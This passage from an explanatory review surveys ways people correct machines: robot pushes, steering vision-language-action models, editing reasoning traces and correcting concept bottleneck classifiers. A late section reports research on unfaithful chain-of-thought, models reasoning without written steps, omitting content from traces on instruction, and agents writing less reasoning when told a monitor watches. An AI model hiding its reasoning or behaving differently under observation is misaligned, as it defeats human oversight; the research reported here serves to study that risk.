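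The rule works only when the side effect is smaller than the intended change. If she had lowered the cup by only 0.1 and dragged it 0.3 closer to the laptop, the robot would have learned (0, −0.3), which contains only the mistake. Updating everything would have given (0.1, −0.3), which at least includes the change she intended.

A robot can also misread corrections if it interprets each push separately when the person needs several pushes to make one change. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), a two-armed robot is carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can move only one arm at a time. She pushes the nearer arm away from the wet patch, which brings the arms together and squeezes the bag, then moves the other arm to make room. If the robot learns from the first push alone, it infers that she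 wants the groceries squeezed.

Li and colleagues' method considers the whole sequence of pushes so far. For each possible set of weights, it adds up how good the path was after each push, subtracts the effort, and compares the total with the best a person with those weights could have achieved. In experiments online and with a real robot, this worked better than treating each push separately or waiting until the end to learn from the final path.

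### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the basic update with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm began each of three tasks with a wrong objective: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants saw the desired path and had to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that went back to its original path.

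With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the target. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.8. They did not find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode", which is consistent with the robot replanning without warning.

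The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections and needed fewer corrections overall than the other robot, which was easy to beat because it was built to retain nothing from each push. A robot that bends its path where someone pushes, without learning anything, would be a harder test, but Losey and colleagues tried that only in simulation.

In simulations of a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the one-feature rule reduced the number of moments at which the person had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56. The results were more mixed when twelve real people compared the two versions of the update. When the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, the one-feature rule produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle, which was already right, but learned the height less accurately than the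 full update.

The one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt they had less to undo, but it didn't significantly reduce the force they used or the time they spent pushing. All but one of the participants in the two studies had a technical background, and those in the second study knew which rule the robot was using, so people who haven't heard of features may well push differently.

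### When the robot has no feature for the reason

In all these tests, the true reason for the push was among the robot's features. Suppose instead that the robot has features for height and for distance from the person, but none for the laptop. The person pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop, and accidentally raises it a little. The update can only adjust the weights on the robot's existing features, so the robot may learn that she wants the cup carried higher.

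Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't help when none of the robot's hypotheses is right, because the robot is still only choosing among them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains this problem and proposes that the robot estimate how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and learn less when the explanation is poor.

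*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) suggests judging this by effort. If the sideways push raised the cup by a centimetre, a gentle upward push would have done the same with far less effort. She probably wasn't trying to change the height, so the robot should learn little about height from her push. This seems sensible, although it presumably also discounts deliberate pushes by someone who finds the arm awkward to move.

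A robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false, but it still carries coffee over the laptop. To fix that, it needs a new feature, which a person can teach it by repeatedly moving the arm from directly over the laptop, where the problem is worst, to where the problem disappears. The robot trains a small network to output a number that falls along each of these movements, and adds that number to its list of features.

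Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop can be an ambiguous correction, because it also moves the arm away from the cup beside the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person edits the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement in an extended-reality display while the person shifts or changes the objects around it until the movement becomes acceptable. Because the movement stays the same, the edited object must be the reason it became acceptable.

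In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When the corrections moved the robot's arm, every model tested learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned to avoid the laptop itself. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The corrections moved the arm, and half of them were made with a closed cup and labelled as showing no preference. Models that received information about objects' properties learned the distinction, while an earlier method without that information treated both cups alike.

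The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how readily other people would think of moving the laptop. The method also works best in a virtual scene that exists for teaching. In a real room, a person may move a laptop because they want to use it.

### Giving a new instruction

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that accepts instructions in words and learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. A VLA has no list of weights that a push could adjust, so the obvious way to correct it is to tell it to do something else.

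In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They had a robot begin one task, changed the instruction partway through, and checked whether it completed the new task. They repeated this from many points in each task and for every possible new task, and called the average success rate the steerability score. They tested three VLAs on ten simulated tasks in a single scene. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time when the instruction stayed the same throughout. Their steerability scores were 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.295 for MolmoAct and 0.403 for π0.5.

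The robots often continued the original task, much as the search agents kept answering the user's first question. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Each demonstration follows one instruction throughout, so once the gripper is closing on the oven door, the network can predict the next movement from the image alone and can learn to ignore the instruction.

They estimate how much the words matter in a given situation s with a quantity from information theory:

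I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

H measures how uncertain the robot's next action A is. The first term is the uncertainty when the instruction L is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty once it is known. If the two are equal, the instruction has no effect on what the robot does. Across different models and training methods, the difference between the two terms had a correlation of 0.74 with steerability, and calculating it takes much less computation than thousands of test runs. It doesn't measure whether the robot responds to instructions correctly.

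Chen and colleagues generated movements that lead from the middle of one task into another, concentrating on situations where the instruction had little effect, and trained π0.5 on them. They then trained it further on its own successful switches. In simulation, this raised steerability by about ten percentage points. In a real kitchen set-up, where they left out the second stage, the original model switched tasks successfully 7% of the time. After training on ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded at 90% of single tasks but only 33% of switches. With the generated movements, it succeeded at 73% of switches and slightly fewer single tasks, 85%.

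These tests involve switching between whole tasks the robot already knows. They don't show whether a robot would respond to "a bit lower", which is closer to what a person with a hand on the robot's arm is trying to convey.

### One sentence after a failure

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) focused on small adjustments. They first sorted the failures of two VLAs on 90 unfamiliar simulated tasks. The percentages are shares of the instructions that each model failed at least once.

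| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 47% | 50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image when asked for the middle of the row |
| Perceived the wrong object | 25% | 22% | Takes a can when asked for the milk |
| Moved too far or not far enough | 23% | 22% | Reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres too shallow |
| Lost the plan | 5% | 7% | Completes the first step and abandons the second |

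Their system, CorrectVLA, deals with the third kind of failure. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns it into a direction, a rough size and a time window. On the next attempt, the system adds a small movement to whatever the VLA outputs:

corrected action = VLA's action + bias

"More" means between 50% and 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The bias, which leaves the VLA's weights unchanged, grows from zero at the start of the window and shrinks back to zero at the end. The robot then acts without it.

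Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm after training, and the robot began to miss its grasps. The robot then received one sentence of correction for each set of ten trials that failed. With these corrections, its success at picking up and placing a familiar object rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two set-ups, and its success with an unfamiliar object rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The sentences took 40 to 80 seconds to write. The robot failed all 30 attempts at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, with and without correction.

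In simulation, retrying with a correction recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some recoveries may be luck, because the experiment had no comparison with retrying without a correction. When GPT-5 mini wrote corrections from the same videos, they recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts. GPT-5 mini is a small model and was given a basic prompt, but Kwon and colleagues point out that the much stronger GPT-6 Astra also makes errors of height, angle and timing when it controls a robot directly.

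A correction can also break attempts that would have succeeded. Without correction, the robot put a mug in a microwave and closed the door in 41 of 50 attempts. When Kwon and colleagues applied the correction to all 50, it rescued five of the nine failures but spoiled eight of the 41 successes, reducing the total to 38. Applying a correction to every attempt works best when the robot makes the same mistake every time, as it did after its base moved.

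CorrectVLA therefore treats a correction as a command, though the robot obeys it repeatedly. It does not infer why the person wanted the arm lower, and the person has to give a new sentence for each new task.

### Key presses during the task

Kwon and colleagues argue that a bias can't make up for a missing target or plan, because it can't express something like "the other bowl". They wrote corrections only for tasks they had classed as movement errors, so apart from the shirt and the boxes, they mostly argued for this limit and didn't test it.

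Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, show that a user who indicates roughly the right direction can sometimes change which object a robot picks up. They used π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model that generates movements one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The first tokens describe the broad shape of the movement, and later ones fill in the detail. When a user presses the key for "left", the system converts a leftward movement into tokens and puts the first few at the start of the sequence. The model then generates the rest of the movement based on those tokens, the camera images and the instruction.

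The number of inserted tokens determines how much control the user has. In one test, the robot had to pick up one of four blocks, and the instruction didn't specify which. It went for the block in the user's direction 38% of the time with one inserted token, every time with two, and 94% of the time with six. Inserting six also made the path less direct, because the model had less chance to refine the movement and tended to overshoot.

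With four blocks of different colours and shapes, the robot always picked the wrong one for two of the four instructions. When a user steered it towards the right block, it succeeded every time, and the user had to steer for less than a quarter of the movement. CorrectVLA applies a fixed bias, but here the user watches and can keep pressing keys until the gripper is above the right block, leaving the grasp to the model.

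Seven people then tried the system on two household tasks. Steering raised the success rate for putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing it from 10.0% to 72.5%, and cut the median time from 74 seconds to 42. The second task was to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate as a temporary spot. The robot never completed this alone because it has no memory of what it has already moved. When each of the three necessary moves was counted as a third of the task, its score rose from 16.7% alone to 93.8% with steering, because the users could remember which moves had been made.

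Chan and Kao suggest that the same key presses without the model would have slammed the drawer, but they didn't test this, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the robot. The system also doesn't learn from the user's help, so if the robot reaches for the wrong block another time, someone has to press the keys again.

### Keeping the reason for a new scene

OopsieRecover, described by Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, comes closest to the original idea of a correction as evidence, without needing a fixed list of features. When a robot is about to fail, a person takes over, moves the arm as it should have moved, hands back control and describes the reason in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model that handles both images and text then proposes a cost with this form:

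cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For the mug, it might be 1 only when the mug is near the plate. The correction term then measures how far the mug tilts, the task term keeps the robot making progress, and λ sets their relative weight.

The system checks its proposal against the recording. The cost just before the person took over should be higher than while they were in control, and high enough to trigger a correction. If a proposal fails either check, the model revises it. Later, in a different kitchen, the system finds the mug and the plate again, has the unchanged VLA suggest several movements, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the lowest cost.

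Bahety and colleagues compared OopsieRecover with fine-tuning the VLA on the same takeovers. In simulation, fine-tuning helped when the robot started from the positions in which people had corrected it, but not when the objects moved or the kitchen changed. OopsieRecover helped in all these cases. On one coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many. On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages with OopsieRecover, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method.

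In a narrower test, the system learned from one takeover to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then drove the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes, and each time the system recognised the danger and avoided a collision.

The system may have succeeded in simulation partly because the simulator accurately predicted what each movement would do. On the real robot, it had to use a simpler model. The system's cost functions also describe only where things are, so they can't represent a reason such as "you're gripping the egg too hard". And if none of the movements it considers would help, the system has no good option.

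| Method | What the person provides | What it can fix | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSteer | A new instruction during the task | Failure to switch to another familiar task | Needs retraining; untested on small adjustments |
| CorrectVLA | One sentence after a failure | Movements that are off by a similar amount each time | Can spoil good attempts; no transfer to new tasks |
| Token steering | Key presses during the task | Wrong objects, and forgotten steps if the user remembers them | Someone has to watch; nothing is kept |
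| OopsieRecover | A few takeovers, with reasons in words | Repeated mistakes of position, including in new scenes | Can't represent force; depends on good tracking and prediction |

The success rates in these studies aren't comparable, because the tasks and some of the underlying models differ. The kinds of failure are easier to compare. Misunderstood instructions and wrong objects accounted for roughly 70% of the failing instructions in Kwon and colleagues' survey. Key presses can correct some of these failures, and so can a new instruction if the robot responds to it. A bias on the movement probably can't, unless the objects are in the same places every time.

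OopsieRecover's gate addresses CorrectVLA's problem with the microwave, where the correction applied even when nothing was wrong. But a gate also relies on a guess about why the person intervened. A robot that has learned to keep mugs upright near a plate still has to tilt one to empty it into the sink. If every takeover happened at the plate, a gate that is always on could pass both of the system's checks, and the robot would resist tilting the mug at the sink too.

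## Editing the machine's reasons

When a machine writes down its reasons, a person can edit them directly, whereas a robot has to infer why someone pushed it. The traveller, for example, could replace the Lisbon agent's line "50 minutes is enough to reach the venue" with "Allow 90 minutes from landing to the venue", which would rule out every flight that lands after 8:30.

This works only if the agent's choice depends on the line she changed. If the agent uses the request to write that line and then uses the line to make its choice, changing the line can change the choice. But the agent may reach its choice by some other route and write the line alongside it, much as people sometimes settle on a holiday and then think up reasons for it. In that case, editing the line may do nothing. Often the choice probably depends partly on the line, which makes the effect of an edit hard to predict.

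Researchers have tried editing the written reasoning of language models and the named concepts, such as "bone spur", inside image classifiers. Written reasoning can cover any subject, but the answer depends on it only loosely. A list of concepts is much more restrictive, but a designer can force the model to compute its answer from those concepts.

### A tree of reasons

Most people don't read reasoning traces, let alone edit them. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular chatbot users. Nine rarely looked at the reasoning and two never did. The researchers built a system called Hippo to make the traces easier to read and change.

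Hippo starts with a trace from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. GPT-4o sorts the text into topics and subtopics, which Hippo displays as a tree. For a question about where to go for spring break, "beach destinations" might have Cancun and some quieter beaches beneath it. The user can edit, delete, regenerate or add to any node. GPT-4o also flags passages where the user is likely to know more than the model, such as "Wait, what is the user's budget?", and Hippo stops extending the tree there until the user answers or skips the question. An early version stopped at every node, which demanded too much attention. When the user finishes, Hippo replaces the model's reasoning with the edited text and requests a new answer.

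Each participant used Hippo for one dilemma and an ordinary block of editable reasoning for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent any help. Participants then rated nine statements from 1 to 7, including these:

| Statement | Ordinary trace | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
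| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my potential decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I could see myself using this for high-stakes decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I was fairly cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

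The results for control and understanding are fairly convincing. The result for confidence is weaker, since one p-value just under 0.05 among nine questions could easily be due to chance. Pang and colleagues chose the sample size to detect large differences, so the last three rows don't show that Hippo made no difference.

Hippo's questions seem to have mattered more than its editing tools. Every participant answered them, but people rarely changed the tree without being asked. With the ordinary trace, only four participants typed anything about their own experience. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." A chatbot could ask about a budget without showing any reasoning, but the study didn't compare Hippo with one that did this.

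The ratings also don't measure whether the edits worked. Pang and colleagues say they didn't systematically analyse how the model responded to feedback, but they do give examples. One participant told Hippo that a friend tended to gaslight people, and the final advice included what to do if the friend did so. The remark clearly affected the answer, but it might have had the same effect if typed into an ordinary chat box. Hippo also highlights the nodes that match each sentence of the answer, but it matches them by meaning, so a highlighted node may not have influenced the sentence.

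Working on the reasoning made seven participants more cautious about the answer and seven less cautious. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer because they had spent time on the reasoning, which is a problem if the reasoning is persuasive but wrong.

### Redoing the steps that follow

An edit to one step can make later steps wrong. *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes handling this through conversation, using a prompt that tells the model to number its steps and request any changes from the user before answering. After a change, the model is supposed to redo only the steps that logically depend on it, then request changes again.

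Yoo's example is a nine-step plan for making language models treat minority dialects fairly. Step 4 is to analyse sources of disparity, such as too little training data. The user objects that not all variation between dialects comes from underrepresentation, and the model then rewrites steps 5 to 9. Step 5 was to collect more examples, and now also includes correcting old ones that people had mislabelled. Step 6 now covers classifiers that mistake dialect for toxic language.

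The revised plan looks better, but the model decided which steps the change affected, and it could miss one. The prompt also includes an instruction to base the final answer strictly on the latest version of the steps, but the model might not follow it. Yoo reports no user study or measurements, so the example only shows what the method looks like when it goes well.

Co-CoT works with almost any chatbot because the steps are part of the visible conversation. But a reasoning model may have worked through the problem in a hidden trace before it lists the steps. The user would then be editing a write-up of the reasoning, without being able to edit the trace itself.

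### What a deletion leaves behind

In a long conversation, the model may repeat an early assumption in later answers. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes a workspace for finding and changing such assumptions. It stores each exchange as a card that holds the prompt and response, any reasoning the provider makes available, a graph of that reasoning, the user's notes, and a record of where each item came from.

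In their example, a user asks for the "Brother animal of a fox", then selects a passage of the reasoning, adds the note "maybe from a children's book", excludes unwanted parts, and starts a new branch of the conversation. The workspace keeps the old branch for comparison. So far, the prototype lets people view and navigate the cards, but the edits that would change what the model receives are still a proposal. The evaluation has no results yet.

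The proposal is useful mainly because Conklin and North consider carefully how a deletion can fail. Suppose the traveller deletes "50 minutes is enough" after the agent has used it to draw up a shortlist. The shortlist is still in the context window, so the agent may well choose from it. The workspace would therefore look for later passages that seem to rely on the deleted one and mark them for review, although it can only infer those links from the text.

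The model can make the same assumption again even after a thorough deletion, because the request that led to it hasn't changed, so replacing a bad assumption is probably safer than deleting it. A replacement such as "Allow 90 minutes" gives the model something new to work with, even if the old line never had any influence. In the interruption experiments, text inserted into a trace often changed the answer.

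A deletion on the screen may also never reach the model. Conklin and North describe how several companies handle reasoning from earlier turns:

- OpenAI provides a summary and keeps the reasoning itself in encrypted form. Removing a line from the summary doesn't remove it from the encrypted text, which the model may use again.
- DeepSeek's interface returns the reasoning in readable form but ignores it on later turns unless the request includes tools. Without tools, an edit to old reasoning would have no effect.
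- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires the program to send back the complete earlier message, including its reasoning, which makes it risky to cut anything out.

Companies have a commercial reason to hide traces, because competitors can train their own models on them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it mentioned competitive advantage but also gave a safety reason. It wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, which meant not training the trace to please users, and it didn't want users to see what an untrained trace might contain. This is reasonable, since training a trace to look acceptable could make it less informative. But hiding the trace prevents users from finding or correcting mistakes in it.

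### Correcting a named concept

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that has to describe an image in a fixed list of terms before it labels it. One part of the model, g, turns the image x into concepts, and another part, f, turns the concepts into a label:

x → g → concepts → f → label

In the strict version, f never receives the image, so the label can depend only on the concepts. The design guarantees this, whereas it is a problematic assumption that an answer depends on the written reasoning given for it.

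*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a skin photograph in which the model detects dots on unmarked skin. A user can correct this by changing the value for "dots" from 1 to 0. To see how such a correction changes a label, imagine a model that decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist, with these invented weights:

score = −2 + 1.5 × irregular border + 1.2 × several colours + 1.8 × dots

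probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The model recommends a referral if the probability is above 50%.

| Concepts used | Irregular border | Several colours | Dots | Score | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 73% | Refer |
| Dots corrected | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 31% | Don't refer |
| Dots and border corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 67% | Refer |

The clinician sees that the dots are air bubbles in the gel under the lens and removes them from the model's evidence. The probability falls from 73% to 31%, and the label changes. She corrects only what she can see, and the model recalculates the probability, whereas with an override she would have had to weigh all the evidence herself. A correction doesn't always change the label. A clinic that referred everyone above 20% would refer this patient with or without the dots.

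*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces the design back to work from 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and became considerably more accurate when the researchers corrected wrong concepts. Later researchers have mostly asked why such corrections don't always improve accuracy.

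### Which concept to check

A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a busy clinician will check only a few. *Measuring What Matters* therefore lets the user correct up to b concepts, which the system picks by how strongly each affects the label. In the skin example, dots have the largest weight, so the clinician should check them first.

The effect of an edit depends heavily on which concepts are changed. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on misclassified images that weakened some of the active concepts and measured the model's confidence in its wrong answer. Weakening random concepts had almost no effect, but weakening those that had contributed strongly and were absent from the image often fixed the answer. The new model also passed each correction on to related concepts in a hierarchy, and its corrections fixed 19% more images than those in an earlier model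 without a hierarchy.

When a user can make only a few corrections, it helps if the model uses each one to update related concepts. If a user says that a bird has webbed feet, the model might also raise its estimate that the bill is flat. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), spreading corrections this way improved the model's predictions for the uncorrected concepts on two versions of a standard set of bird photographs. Even on the version with an incomplete list of concepts, the model named the right bird over 90% of the time after the researchers had corrected every concept on the list.

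No clinician took part in these tests. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a user by copying the true concept values from the dataset, so the user never makes a mistake. Some simulations also rely on the correct answer. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model classifies an image from a caption, and the simulated user adds one concept to the caption, the top-ranked one for the correct species. Accuracy on the 20 flower species that the model confused most often rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, but someone who knew which species to look up could have just told the model the answer.

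Real users also do more than correct mistakes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports studies with experts and laypeople. Only about half of the experts' interventions corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features for other reasons. Laypeople who used an accurate model also mostly made such adjustments, while those who used an inaccurate one intervened more and reversed more of their changes. Both groups intervened less over time. They seem to have been experimenting to see how the model worked. That is useful in itself, but it means a program shouldn't treat every change as a statement of fact.

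### When a true correction makes things worse

In the skin example, the mole might actually have an irregular border that the model missed. The model would then have had two concepts wrong, but the errors cancelled out and it correctly recommended a referral. The clinician's correction of the dots was accurate, but it led the model to send the patient home. To keep the referral, she would have had to notice the border as well.

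Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, give a general measure of this. Let S be the set of concepts that a user has corrected, R(S) the model's average error after those corrections, and R(∅) its average error with none. The harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

If η(S) is positive, correcting those concepts makes the model worse on average across patients. The most important cause Verghese and colleagues identify is an incomplete list of concepts.

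Correcting a model's concepts can raise its average accuracy and still turn some right answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthened the concepts that were present in each image. On the bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The corrections fixed roughly 830 photographs, about 61% of the original errors, but introduced errors in about 440 that the model had classified correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, they fixed 41% of the errors and introduced errors in under 3% of the right answers.

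Incomplete lists also encourage leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name doesn't suggest. A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and training favours any number that helps to predict the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the value of "young" because the team helped it to recognise men.

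In the skin example, the model might learn to give dots on dangerous moles a value of 1 and dots on harmless ones a value of 0.6. A clinician looking at a harmless mole sees that the dots are real and confirms them by setting the value to 1. The score rises by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, although she only agreed with the model.

One way to detect leakage is to check whether a model is more accurate than the true concepts allow. If the best possible predictor could reach only 80% accuracy from the true concepts, and the model reaches 88% from its own, the extra eight points must come from other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus. Another way is to correct every concept and measure the model's accuracy. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor performance after correction always indicates leakage,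 but good performance doesn't rule it out.

Preventing leakage entirely makes a model less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs deliberately allow leakage, giving f a second, unnamed channel for whatever the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several leaky models respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. The paper argues that leakage is harmless if a correction doesn't erase the extra information and if the model's information about each concept stays with that concept.

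Verghese and colleagues examined two formal conditions of this kind and proved that they aren't enough to prevent harmful corrections. In some cases that satisfy one condition exactly and the other as closely as anyone likes, correcting a concept still increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. In their experiments, training a model to do well after a user had corrected every concept made the final result safer, but some corrections along the way could still do harm. They therefore added a training penalty whenever one more correction increased the error. Together, the two kinds of training made harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging without making the model less accurate.

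Sometimes the clinician notices something that isn't on the list. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces f with a language model, so a user can add a new concept in words while the system is running. Leakage is a problem here too, and on one dataset it was severe enough to undermine the usual corrections.

All of this assumes the clinician is right. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares models whose labels depend on their concepts to different degrees. Stronger dependence increased both the gain from right corrections and the loss from wrong ones. A model that responds well to a good clinician's corrections will therefore respond just as readily when a tired clinician removes dots that are really there.

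### Marking a reason as wrong

A classifier can also give the right label for a bad reason. Doctors often photograph a worrying mole next to a ruler, so a classifier can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. When it labels such a photograph correctly, the user has no label to correct, but the classifier is likely to miss a dangerous mole photographed without a ruler.

In explanatory interactive learning, the system shows its reason along with its prediction, and the user can reject the reason while accepting the prediction. Teso and Kersting described the approach in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). The system picks a case, predicts a label and highlights the parts of the input that mattered most. If the user marks a ruler in a photograph as irrelevant, the system makes copies of the photograph with the ruler area filled in at random. It trains on these copies, all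 with the same label, so the ruler no longer helps it predict the label.

In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had already shown how to put such marks directly into training. In simplified form, the network minimises

prediction error + λ × sum over pixels of (Aᵢ × sensitivityᵢ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 if the user marked pixel i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity is a derivative that measures how much the prediction would change if pixel i changed slightly. The network pays a cost for relying on marked pixels, and λ determines how high the cost is.

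Some of a classifier's reasons can't be tied to a particular part of an image. In *Right for the Right Concept* (2021), Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting trained a classifier on computer-generated scenes in which large cubes belonged to one class and were also grey, so it could learn to look for grey cubes. Marking pixels can't separate size from colour, because the same pixels show both. If the reasons are given as named concepts, a user can tell the system to ignore colour.

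These marks change the network's weights, so they usually help with later cases rather than the one on the screen. A mistaken mark also affects every later case. The approach depends on the highlighted area being what the network used. Marking the ruler as irrelevant also doesn't train the network to use the right features. If every dangerous mole in the training photographs also has a pen mark beside it, the network may switch from relying on the ruler to relying on the pen mark.

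### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A language model's design doesn't force its answer to depend on the reasons it writes. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a few multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and justified it with plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. A user trying to correct the mistake by editing that reasoning would have found no mention of the pattern to delete.

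Models that reason at length before answering do this too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1, the model behind Hippo, mentioned the hint in only 39% of these cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. Both models are now old, and hints planted by researchers are an unusual influence, but a tree built from one of these reasoning traces would often have left out the main reason for the answer.

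*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether edits work. They cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied strongly on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability and no written reasoning, questions that take people about three minutes. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According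 to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

The exact figure is uncertain because Astra came close to the top of the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks, and possibly anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Whichever figure is right, almost any single step in booking the Lisbon trip would take a person less time.

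A model that can work something out silently may still use its written reasoning when it has some. But if the traveller deletes an easy step, the model can redo it without writing it down, so she won't see it happen. Edits are more likely to matter in long problems, where the model needs the text to keep track of what it has done.

The trend is unlikely to reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training lets models do more without written reasoning, and that later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. The UK institute tested this kind of control by telling models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models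 were following explicit instructions, the results don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model might do the same for a user who reads and edits its trace.

Traces are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they could read the reasoning than when they had only the actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But even an informative trace may not be a good place to intervene, because editing it may not change the process that produces the decision.

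The traveller can run a rough test herself by changing the journey from the airport to five hours and seeing whether the agent still proposes the flight that lands at 9:10. As Conklin and North point out, a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so she would need to try both versions several times. If the agent keeps choosing that flight, the line about the journey doesn't determine its choice. If the choice changes, the result is a bit less conclusive, because a model that reacts to five hours might still ignore 90 minutes.

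## Initiative: when the machine should ask and when the person should step in

The traveller can test or correct the agent's reasons only while she is looking at them, and most of the time she will be doing something else. The agent then has to decide whether to buy the ticket or interrupt her with a question, and she has to decide how closely to watch. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that the machine decide by comparing the expected values of acting, asking and doing nothing.

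### When a question is worth asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied the rule to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Based on its estimate, LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

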